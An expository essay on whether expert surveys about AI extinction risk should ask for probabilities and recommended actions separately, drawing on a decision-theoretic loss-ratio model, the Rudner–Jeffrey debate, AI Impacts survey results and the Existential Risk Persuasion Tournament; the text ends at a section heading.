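# Asking experts for AI risk probabilities and for recommended action as separate questions

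## What it means to ask for a probability and a recommendation separately

Researchers who study opinion about artificial intelligence often ask people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some also ask the same people what society should do about it, such as whether to fund more safety research or slow development down. The first answer is a prediction, while the second also depends on what the person values and what they think would work. Anyone who wants to use the probability in their own calculations needs to know that the person was estimating a likelihood, not choosing a high number to show support for caution.

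Kestin and Soares (2026) asked both questions in nearly their simplest form in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a small March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on Soares's own book. The book argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. They asked each person how probable it was that future AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and offered seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Two questions later, they asked how far the person agreed, on a five-point scale, that reducing the extinction risk "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

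Suppose someone in that audience ticks 5–20% and then strongly agrees with the priority statement. The tick should measure what philosophers call her credence, the probability she actually believes, written p in the formulas below. Kestin and Soares collect a stated probability, r, which is the number (here a range) she gives. Most readers of such surveys treat r and p as the same, and they may often be, but r can differ from p because people answer with some idea of who will read the number. Her agreement with the priority statement is an action recommendation, an answer about what people or governments should do.

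A probability question and an action question are paired when the same respondent answers both. If half of a sample gives probabilities and the other half gives recommendations, comparing the two averages doesn't show whether the people who are more worried also recommend more caution.

A single question about concern can't replace separate questions about probability and recommended action. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. They acknowledge that a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and that the results don't show which.

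### When the number is not the belief

Suppose our respondent would feel much worse about having said 1% before a catastrophe than about having said 20% before nothing happened. Her loss ratio, k, is the weight she gives to understating the risk divided by the weight she gives to overstating it. If she weighs both errors equally, k = 1.

The simplest model charges her the squared distance between her number and what happens, and multiplies the charge by k if the catastrophe comes. In that case her error is 1 − r and she pays k(1 − r)². If no catastrophe comes, her error is r and she pays r². She believes in the catastrophe with probability p, so the penalty she expects is

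k·p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

To find the r that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to r and set it to zero:

−2k·p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 0

which rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = k·p/(1 − p)

(The second derivative, 2k·p + 2(1 − p), is positive, so this is a minimum.) Both sides of the equation are odds, so she multiplies the odds she believes by k and reports the result. With k = 1, the penalty is the Brier score, the standard squared-error score for forecasts, and she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes, r = p.

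If her credence is 1%, her odds are 1 to 99. With k = 5, her stated odds are five times that, which is 5 to 99, so she states a probability of 5/104, or 4.8%. The Harvard survey would not have shown this difference, because both numbers fall in its "under 5%" range. A stated probability is loss-driven if it differs from the credence because k is not 1.

Because k multiplies the odds, the stated probability is close to k times the credence when the credence is very low, but not at higher credences. With k = 5, an expert who believes 10% states 36%, one who believes 50% states 83%, and one who believes 90% states 98%. The factor k can also be below 1. A researcher who dreads looking like an alarmist might have k = 1/5 and state 2.2% when he believes 10%.

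The logarithmic score leads to the same odds formula as the squared penalty. Its penalty for reporting a probability r is −ln r if the catastrophe happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Multiplying the first penalty by k has the same effect on the expert's expected penalty as multiplying her probability of catastrophe by k, so she reports what someone who weighted both errors equally would report if their odds were k times as high. The result is different for a penalty that doesn't reward honesty even when both errors are weighted equally. For example, if she minds the distance between her report and the outcome instead of its square, her best answer is 0 when k·p is smaller than 1 − p and 100% when it is larger, where p is the probability she actually believes.

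An expert can regard extinction as the worst thing that could ever happen and still have k = 1. Suppose extinction does harm D whatever probability r she gives the pollster. Adding p·D to her expected penalty makes the total larger, but p·D doesn't depend on r, so the same r still minimizes the total. For k to rise above 1, she has to think, or at least feel, that understating the probability does some harm of its own, for example because a regulator reads her number and relaxes, or because her name ends up on a reassuring forecast.

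The model is also about reports, not beliefs. If dread makes a person actually believe the catastrophe is more likely, her credence itself has moved, so r still equals p and her answer is not loss-driven in this sense, however poorly founded it may be. Her answer would look much like a loss-driven one from the outside.

Statisticians have studied a related problem that arises when experts are paid for their probabilities. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) worked out what number an expert who maximizes expected utility would give under three payment procedures (lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes). When utility is linear in money, the expert gives the true credence under all three. When it isn't, an expert who already stands to gain or lose from the event may give a different number. Kadane and colleagues call the absence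 of any such interest the no-stakes condition. Under lotteries, this condition is enough for the expert to give the true credence, but under scoring rules and promissory notes the payments must also shrink towards zero.

Everyone has a stake in whether humanity goes extinct, so no respondent meets the no-stakes condition. When respondents are paid for accuracy, that stake can distort the probabilities they report. A survey that doesn't pay for accuracy avoids this distortion. Anything that still pushes the number up must work through the effect the respondent expects her answer to have, or how she feels about giving it.

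### What goes into a recommendation

A recommendation rests on more than a probability. Take some proposed measure, say a large programme of safety research. Besides the credence p, the decision depends on the loss L if the catastrophe happens, the fraction f of the risk that the programme would remove, and its cost C, in the same units as L. The programme lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to p(1 − f), so on average it saves p × L × f. A person who goes by expected value should therefore act when

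p × L × f > C

Dividing through gives the break-even probability, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which she would still recommend the programme:

p* = C/(L × f)

Some invented numbers show how much a recommendation depends on the other quantities. Suppose the loss is 2,000 times the cost of the programme, and the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The break-even probability is then 1/(2,000 × 0.1), or 0.5%. Our respondent, whose credence is 1%, expects the programme to save twice what it costs, so she can recommend it without inflating her estimates. A colleague who puts the risk at 20%, but thinks the research would remove only a thousandth of it, has a break-even probability of 50% and recommends against the programme. Both recommendations follow from their estimates, even though the more pessimistic person makes the less cautious one.

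The rule is a special case of what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called the Bayes criterion. Under this criterion, one multiplies the value of each outcome by the degree of belief in it, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Jeffrey's example is a skater who thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a dunking is bad, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the skater should try the ice. Another of his examples is closer to extinction risk, because a tiny probability is enough to justify acting. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates urges people to inquire even though they may never obtain knowledge. Jeffrey, for amusement, gave knowledge a value of 1,000 and found it rational to inquire even if the probability of obtaining it was as low as .001.

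The p in the rule is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adopts the measure, which may differ from the probability a survey respondent states. A respondent who expects governments to step in might state a low overall probability for that reason, and also recommend that they step in. Kestin and Soares guarded against this by telling people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They were therefore asking for a policy-conditional probability, which is one given on the assumption that governments do, or do not, adopt a stated policy.

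The action question also needs to specify what existing spending to assume. Researchers can ask an expert how to divide additional money given what funders already spend (a marginal allocation), or how to divide a whole budget as if nobody were spending anything yet (an absolute allocation). The same expert's two answers can differ a great deal, because the first projects in a neglected field may remove far more risk than later ones. An expert might want a large share of the whole budget to go to AI safety and still send the next dollar elsewhere.

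The Harvard priority statement is less specific than either. It includes no measure and no indication of how much one would demand, so each respondent has to supply f and C, and someone thinking of an undemanding measure can agree at almost any credence.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and who should weigh the stakes

The idea of keeping the two answers separate goes back to an argument among philosophers of science in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered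 how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Jeffrey's paper replied that anyone who accepts hypotheses must indeed weigh the stakes, and that scientists should therefore stop accepting them. Suppose tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. That may be probable enough to accept the hypothesis if the vaccine is for pet monkeys but not if it is for children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get it. If he accepts or rejects it once and for all, his answer will be wrong for either the physician or the vet. Taking the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for every less demanding use. So the scientist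 should give both of them the same probability and let each decide by the values that apply to their own case. Paired questions follow Jeffrey's plan, except that one person now takes the roles of scientist and physician in turn.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued in 1953 that to determine that the probability is p is just to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that this acceptance also depends on the stakes. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his own view and granted that these difficulties might be fatal to it, but held that they could not support the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

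Jeffrey's answer works better for credences than for surveys. A person can have a credence without accepting anything further about it. But answering a pollster is an act. She has to choose a number, such as 5% rather than 2%, and can foresee who will read it. The loss ratio k is one way to quantify Rudner's worry. Jeffrey's ideal scientist has k = 1, and if Rudner's argument carries over to reporting, it gives a reason why k might differ from 1. It doesn't show that real experts behave this way. Rudner was analysing the method of science, and he left the behaviour of working scientists to sociology and psychology because it is an empirical question.

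According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Isaac Levi answered Rudner in 1960 that professional standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, can spare individual scientists from making ethical judgements. It is hard to see an equivalent standard for someone turning arguments about superhuman AI into a percentage. Heather Douglas challenged the division of labour at an earlier stage, when scientists interpret the evidence. In studies of dioxin and cancer in rats, researchers had to classify disputed tissue samples as benign or cancerous and then extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Both steps required them to weigh the harm to society of underestimating the danger. Stakes that enter at that stage change the credence itself, so a respondent could honestly report a probability that already reflects them.

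More recent work has taken both sides. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who report to policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. An expert whose survey answer will end up in a policy brief is in a similar position to these scientists. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* renews the defense of Jeffrey's response, using theories about how to model rational belief.

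### Three readings of a high number and a cautious recommendation

The woman in the Harvard audience could, for example, answer exactly 10% and also strongly agree that AI risk deserves priority.

Perhaps she means both answers literally. Her credence is 10%, her k is 1, and the size of the loss affects only her recommendation. If so, the two answers can vary independently. If her credence fell to 1%, she would say 1%, and she might still recommend just as much caution.

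Alternatively, the expert may have raised her stated probability because the stakes are high. With k = 5, a stated 10% corresponds to a credence of 2.2%. Anyone who puts her 10% into the rule for acting counts the stakes twice, once in the inflated probability and again in L. Her recommendation might still hold after the correction, because 2.2% is well above a break-even probability of 0.5%.

It may also be impossible to tell from the expert's two answers which account is true, because both accounts predict the same pair. Two answers are not enough to determine the five unknowns p, k, L, f and C.

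## What AI researchers answer when asked both

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers both kinds of question four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 people answered in 2022. Grace and colleagues expanded the survey to six venues in October 2023, and 2,778 people answered.

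AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, the invitations went to 19,874 email addresses and 2,052 people responded. The researchers analysed 1,580 of the responses, after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019, between the first two rounds. Of the 2,652 researchers they contacted, 524 took part. The median respondent gave a 2% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as extinction, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Differences in wording may partly explain the lower figure. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI.

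### The wording

In its last three survey rounds, AI Impacts asked some respondents how probable it was that "future AI advances" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a narrower version, in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, a third group got the general version with a 100-year time limit. No respondent saw more than one version.

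Everyone also got an older question about the long run. Respondents assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The main action question is how much society should prioritize AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Respondents choose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more". Because they are comparing with the present level, their answers are close to judgments about marginal allocation, although they don't have to say what the extra research should displace.

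In 2023 AI Impacts added a question asking which speed of global AI progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic ...". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't need to worry that a careless company would overtake a careful one that slowed down. The answer is only loosely a recommendation, because a researcher could feel most optimistic about slower progress and still oppose every law that might bring it about.

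These two questions match less closely than the two Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience, which both concerned extinction. AI Impacts defines safety research as any AI research that mainly aims to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, rather than to make them more capable. Its examples include work on long-term existential risk, but also on making algorithms easier for people to interpret. Grace and colleagues showed half of their 2023 respondents an extra example about bias in AI models, and it made no detectable difference to the answers. So a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can consistently ask for much more safety research because he worries about discriminatory hiring software.

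Nor is the extinction question policy-conditional, as Kestin and Soares's was. It leaves open what governments and companies do in the meantime.

### A median that doubled

Portfolio.hu reported the 2024 figures below, and the earlier ones come from Grace and colleagues. A dash means that AI Impacts didn't ask the question that year or that neither source gives the figure.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
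|---|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question, median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Want more or much more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Most optimistic with slower progress | – | – | 35% | 34% |
| "Much slower" only | – | – | 5% | 9% |
| Most optimistic with the current speed | – | – | 27% | 29% |
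| Most optimistic with faster progress | – | – | 38% | 34% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the median probability AI researchers gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled, while the share who wanted more safety research rose by two percentage points. At first sight, researchers became more worried but recommended almost the same thing as before.

Most of the doubling arises because, when people answer in round numbers, a few changed answers can make the median jump. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave a probability of at least 10%. If 100 researchers were ordered by their answers, 53 would be below 10%, and the two in the middle would say 5%. If four of the people who said 5% changed their answer to 10%, the two in the middle would say 10%. The median would double, even though 96 people hadn't changed their answers and the mean had risen by only 0.2 percentage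 points.

The actual mean rose slightly more, by about two points. A better measure is the share of people who gave at least 10%, which across all three wordings was 51% in 2024 and about 46.5% in 2023, when the three 2023 results are weighted by number of respondents. In samples of this size (2,637 and 1,489 answers), chance alone would seldom produce a gap of four or five points, provided the mix of wordings was similar in both years, so stated probabilities probably did rise. But the fair comparison is with the share who want more safety research, which rose by two points, and the two changes aren't very far apart.

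Wording can shift the median answer as much as the fourteen months between the surveys did. In the 2023 survey, the general question about AI advances causing extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% for the question about extinction from human inability to control AI. The second question should have received lower answers, because it covers only some of the outcomes included in the first. Presumably, naming a mechanism made extinction easier to imagine.

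The format of the answer also matters. In 2023, when respondents had to divide 100% among five kinds of impact, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, a little over half the mean on the general extinction question. Most people who worry about extinction would expect the five-way figure to be higher, because respondents to that question were assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

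The sample may also have changed. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. AI Impacts left almost a quarter of the 2024 responses out of the analysis, mostly or entirely because it had invited those people by mistake, whereas the 2023 results cover nearly everyone who responded. If people invited by mistake gave lower probabilities in 2023, removing them in 2024 would raise the median even if no one had become more worried. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey think their sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts draws on.

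### Why the recommendations could stay put

Suppose that some researchers really did go from 5% to 10%. There are several reasons why the safety-research answers might hardly register it.

In 2023, 70% of respondents already wanted "more" or "much more" safety research. If those who answered "more" became more worried, they could switch to "much more", but the 70% total would rise only if some of the other 30% changed their answers.

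Researchers also answer relative to the current level of safety research, which can change from year to year. If society did more safety research in 2024 than in 2023, a researcher who answered "more" in both years wanted a larger total the second time. The percentage answering "more" can therefore stay flat while the amount of research they want grows.

Many researchers' credences may also have been well above their break-even probabilities already. Someone whose break-even probability for extra safety research is 0.5% will recommend it whether their credence is 5% or 10%. A researcher's recommendation should change only if their break-even probability lies between their old credence and their new one. If few researchers are in that position, the percentages recommending extra research will barely change even when credences really have risen.

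The loss ratio k explains little of the change over time. A researcher whose stated probability goes from 5% to 10% has multiplied her stated odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If her k was the same in both years, the odds she believes rose by the same factor, whatever k was. If her beliefs had not changed, k would have had to double in fourteen months. A rise in stated probabilities is therefore some evidence that beliefs changed, but it doesn't show how large k was in either year.

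Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers wanting more safety research rose from 49% to 68%, while the median probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The rise in support is far too large to be chance, even though only 167 and 263 people answered. Perhaps researchers thought by 2022 that safety research could achieve more, or perhaps most of them no longer had mainly extinction in mind when they thought about risk. The share who rated Stuart Russell's worry about advanced AI (described below) as important also grew over those six years. But the steady 5% is only weak evidence that opinion about the probability didn't change, because a median at a round number can stay the same while many answers change, as the 2024 result shows.

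From 2022 to 2023, average answers to the two kinds of probability question moved in opposite directions. The mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, though only 149 people had answered it in 2022. The share wanting more safety research rose by two percentage points. Depending on which probability question is chosen, these results could be used to argue that recommendations follow probabilities or that they don't.

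About a third of respondents preferred slower progress in both years, but those who did wanted a bigger slowdown in the second. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, which means that the share choosing "somewhat slower" fell from 30% to about 25%. The share who preferred faster progress fell by about four points. The three totals that Portfolio.hu gives for 2024 add up to 97%, so small differences deserve little weight. The safety-research answers might show a similar shift, but checking this would require separate 2024 figures for "more" and "much more".

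### Who supplies a pair

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question, 661 answered the one about loss of control and 655 answered the one with the 100-year limit. In a different random subset, 1,329 people answered the safety-research question.

Nearly all of those 1,329 people can supply a pair of answers, one on risk and one on safety research, because every participant was also due to get the five-way question and one of the three extinction questions. Only about half of the sample got the general extinction wording, so if AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, about 670 people answered both that question and the safety-research question. In 2022, at most 149 people could have answered both.

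Random assignment makes the group averages comparable, since each subset should resemble the whole. Seeing how one person's answers relate to each other requires the individual responses, which Grace and colleagues have put online in anonymized form.

Even the separate percentages set some limits on how closely the answers can match. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and 35% felt most optimistic about slower progress. Suppose that every single person in the 35% was also in the 58%. That would still leave 23% of researchers who gave at least 5% to something like extinction and did not prefer a slower pace. The same reasoning applies to safety research. If all of the 58% wanted more of it, another 12% must have wanted more while giving extremely bad outcomes less than 5%. (Both figures assume that the subset who got the action question had much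 the same views as everyone else.)

Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If AI has a fair chance of curing diseases and making people rich, slowing it down has a large downside, because everyone waits longer for the benefits. Safety research delays the benefits much less, so it is worth doing at a lower probability of catastrophe. This alone could explain why twice as many researchers wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress, without either group being confused.

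### Important, but not more valuable to work on

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers separate questions about how serious a problem is and how much anyone should work on it. They first summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with a highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is the core of what researchers call the alignment problem. They then asked whether the argument describes an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is.

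Forty-one per cent of respondents called the alignment problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Fifty-seven per cent said it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

This fits the rule for acting, p × L × f > C. A problem is important if the probability p times the loss L is large. Whether it is worth working on also depends on f, the fraction of the risk that the work would remove. That fraction may be small if the problem is very hard, or small today if the dangerous systems don't exist yet. If Grace and colleagues had asked only about importance, a reader could easily have concluded that most AI researchers want their colleagues to switch to working on alignment.

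People from the same population also wanted society to give safety research more priority, by a margin of 70% to 30%. The two results can be consistent because they involve different comparisons. A researcher can think that society neglects AI safety overall and also that the next AI scientist would do just as much good working on something other than alignment.

Grace and colleagues' concern ratings are harder to interpret because they mix likelihood with severity. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Portfolio.hu reports that the 2024 figures were 83% for false information and 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

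This order would be very surprising if people rated concern by multiplying probability by loss. On that basis, a respondent who puts extinction at 5% and regards the spread of deepfakes as certain should be more concerned about deepfakes only if she thinks they do more than a twentieth of the harm of human extinction, which hardly anyone would say. The order may be partly because the concern question covers only the next thirty years, while the general extinction question has no deadline. But concern also seems to depend more on how likely or how close a harm is than on how large it is.

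A survey can avoid this ambiguity by asking about severity and likelihood separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did that in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see summaries of each other's answers in between. Its 272 participants rated severity and likelihood, and separately named their top concerns. Each severity level came with a description of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and less tangible harms, such as harm to rights and democracy.

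### The people who didn't answer

About six in seven of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey, and in 2024 it was nine in ten. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the published probabilities will be too high, and so will the reported demand for safety research. Readers may also be wary because the money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have a strong interest in reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

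Grace and colleagues reply that such response rates are normal. One review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%, and a comparable survey of life scientists got 15.7%. They kept the invitation vague so that people would decide whether to take part before they knew much about the contents. They also ran a small trial, offering some people $50 and others nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to everyone, which should have drawn in some people with no particular interest in the subject.

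They also checked whether the respondents were representative. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities. But even if this tenth of the sample gave answers 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, leaving them out would lower the mean by only about two points. Overrepresentation of people already interested in AI risk therefore can't account for most of a 16% mean, though non-respondents could still differ in some way that nobody measured.

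Grace and colleagues concede more about accuracy. Their respondents are experts in AI, but nothing suggests they are especially skilled at forecasting. Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. The gap was still 56 years in 2024. The public's estimates of AI extinction risk have shifted far more when a question came with examples of other unlikely events.

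The survey's conditions also bear on whether these numbers are loss-driven. AI Impacts promised to anonymize the results, so nobody's name would be attached to a reassuring or an alarming forecast. One answer among 1,321 hardly changes the published median, so a respondent has little practical reason to inflate hers, though she might still do it because a low number feels irresponsible. Some respondents may also have a reason to understate their numbers. Of the researchers who were asked about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said those concerns come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who believes that may be reluctant to sound like the people he thinks are confused, even on an anonymous form.

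### Main concerns and calls to slow down

Portfolio.hu reports a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. It gives no probabilities from the same people. It points out that the study used a different sample and method from AI Impacts' survey, and that the 3% doesn't refute AI Impacts' numbers, although the two surveys seem to point in opposite directions.

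The two results are easy to reconcile. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen, and may well name misinformation as her main concern. An open question with room for one main answer records only each person's top concern, so it can't show how many people ranked extinction second. The question also didn't cover how likely extinction is or what should be done about it, so the 3% doesn't measure the share of AI researchers who think extinction is a serious possibility, or the share who want something done about it.

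In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. This is probably the survey that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, since the results fit. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech.ro, 39.2% of the researchers Cybernews surveyed wanted frontier development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

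That is well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2024 round. Opinion may have shifted in the nearly two years between the surveys, and Cybernews ran its survey while current and former employees of AI companies were publicly warning about loss of control. But Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. Cybernews also asked what should happen to frontier systems and offered a pause as an option, while AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress in general would make people feel most optimistic.

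Cybernews also asked its respondents about risk, and 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Those who wanted to slow down may not all have had such a system in mind. When Cybernews asked about the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, while 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

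Plausibility ratings are also a poor substitute for probabilities. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues has the same limitation. In it, 36% of the computational linguists surveyed agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. One researcher might call a 2% risk "somewhat plausible" while another reserves the phrase for risks of 40%. Without a number from each of them, there is no way to compare their credences with a break-even probability or tell whether k has distorted their answers.

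## The view that the two answers come apart

Someone who wants governments to take AI risk seriously doesn't need a high probability to make her case. Suppose she thinks AI has a 0.38% chance of wiping out humanity this century. With about eight billion people alive, that is 30 million deaths on average. A $10 billion programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save around 300,000 lives on average, at about $33,000 each, and rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent a death. The case is much stronger if she also cares about the generations who would never be born. She doesn't need to inflate her estimate to 3%, and on this view people like her report the probability they believe.

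Advocates sometimes argue for action from low probabilities. Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, urges policymakers to spend far more on AI alignment, and suggests in a note to the letter that politicians who honestly put the risk at perhaps 1% would still have to agree. The letter itself makes the cruder claim that a government spending 8,000 times less on alignment than on its military must believe AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. Commenters replied that a budget should depend on how much good the extra money does, not just on the size of the risk. Lee had assumed in a footnote that extra money reduces both risks about equally well. Without that assumption, nobody can work out a person's probability from her budget, or the reverse.

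### The tournament

The main evidence for this view comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other possible causes of global disaster. Over four stages, they wrote forecasts with reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the tournament offered prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy.

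The organisers hoped that people who disagreed would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

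The teams also summarised the arguments behind their members' numbers. People with low forecasts argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. People with high forecasts replied that an AI could improve itself until it had weapons nobody has thought of, and that it would only need to succeed once. The arguments Hadshar lists are all about what AI systems and people will do, and none is that a low number would be irresponsible. That fits the view that participants were estimating a likelihood, although someone who had raised her number out of caution might not have written that down.

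### Where the money should go

Participants also divided resources among different risks in surveys before and after the tournament. In one question, they had an additional $10,000 to spend on avoiding existential risk. In another, they allocated the time of 100 new generalist researchers. In the last, they imagined that no government, organisation or individual was spending anything to avoid catastrophes, and then divided $50 billion.

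The two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, and AI risk got the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' later answer on the $50 billion, where nuclear risk came first and AI second. These rankings give little sign that the groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Hadshar considers this the main thing the allocation answers add to the forecasts, because even people who put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1% wanted the next dollar to go to AI risk.

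The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to what the world already spends, so these questions are about marginal allocations. The $50 billion question is about an absolute allocation, and AI's share was smallest on it in both groups and both surveys. Hadshar suggests that the forecasters thought AI was underfunded, although the superforecasters still thought it should get less money than nuclear risk overall.

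An invented example shows how one person can hold both opinions. Suppose each doubling of the nuclear budget prevents 3 units of harm and each doubling of the AI budget prevents 2. Spending x on a field then prevents w × log₂(x) units of harm, where w is 3 for nuclear risk and 2 for AI, and the good done by the next dollar is proportional to w/x. If nothing had been spent yet, the best split of $50 billion would be 3 to 2, or $30 billion for nuclear risk and $20 billion for AI. But if the world already spends $9 billion on nuclear risk and $1 billion on AI, w/x is 3/9 for nuclear risk and 2/1 for AI. The next dollar does six times as much good in AI, so all of the extra $10,000 should go there.

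The superforecasters' probabilities also make it unsurprising that the order on the $50 billion question could change. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Suppose one person held all four median beliefs and wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible among people alive today. She would consider nuclear weapons the greater danger if a typical catastrophe short of extinction killed more than about 14% of humanity, and AI the greater danger if it killed less. If she also gave weight to future generations, she would consider AI the greater danger by a wide margin.

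The group of respondents had also changed slightly. The 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey had a median forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction, compared with 0.38% for all 88 who made that forecast. AI may have dropped to second place partly because some of the more worried forecasters didn't answer the later survey.

The allocation answers are weaker evidence of caution than they first appear. Participants had to divide the money among risks, so even someone who thought all of it would be wasted had to put it somewhere. The answers show which risk a person would put first, but not whether she would take money from hospitals to reduce it. Superforecasters also thought AI was the most likely of the risks to cause extinction, so someone who cared mainly about extinction could put AI first for that reason alone. The result shows that people can make AI the priority despite giving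 it a low probability, but superforecasters may still not have wanted society to do a lot about it.

### Could the experts have inflated their numbers?

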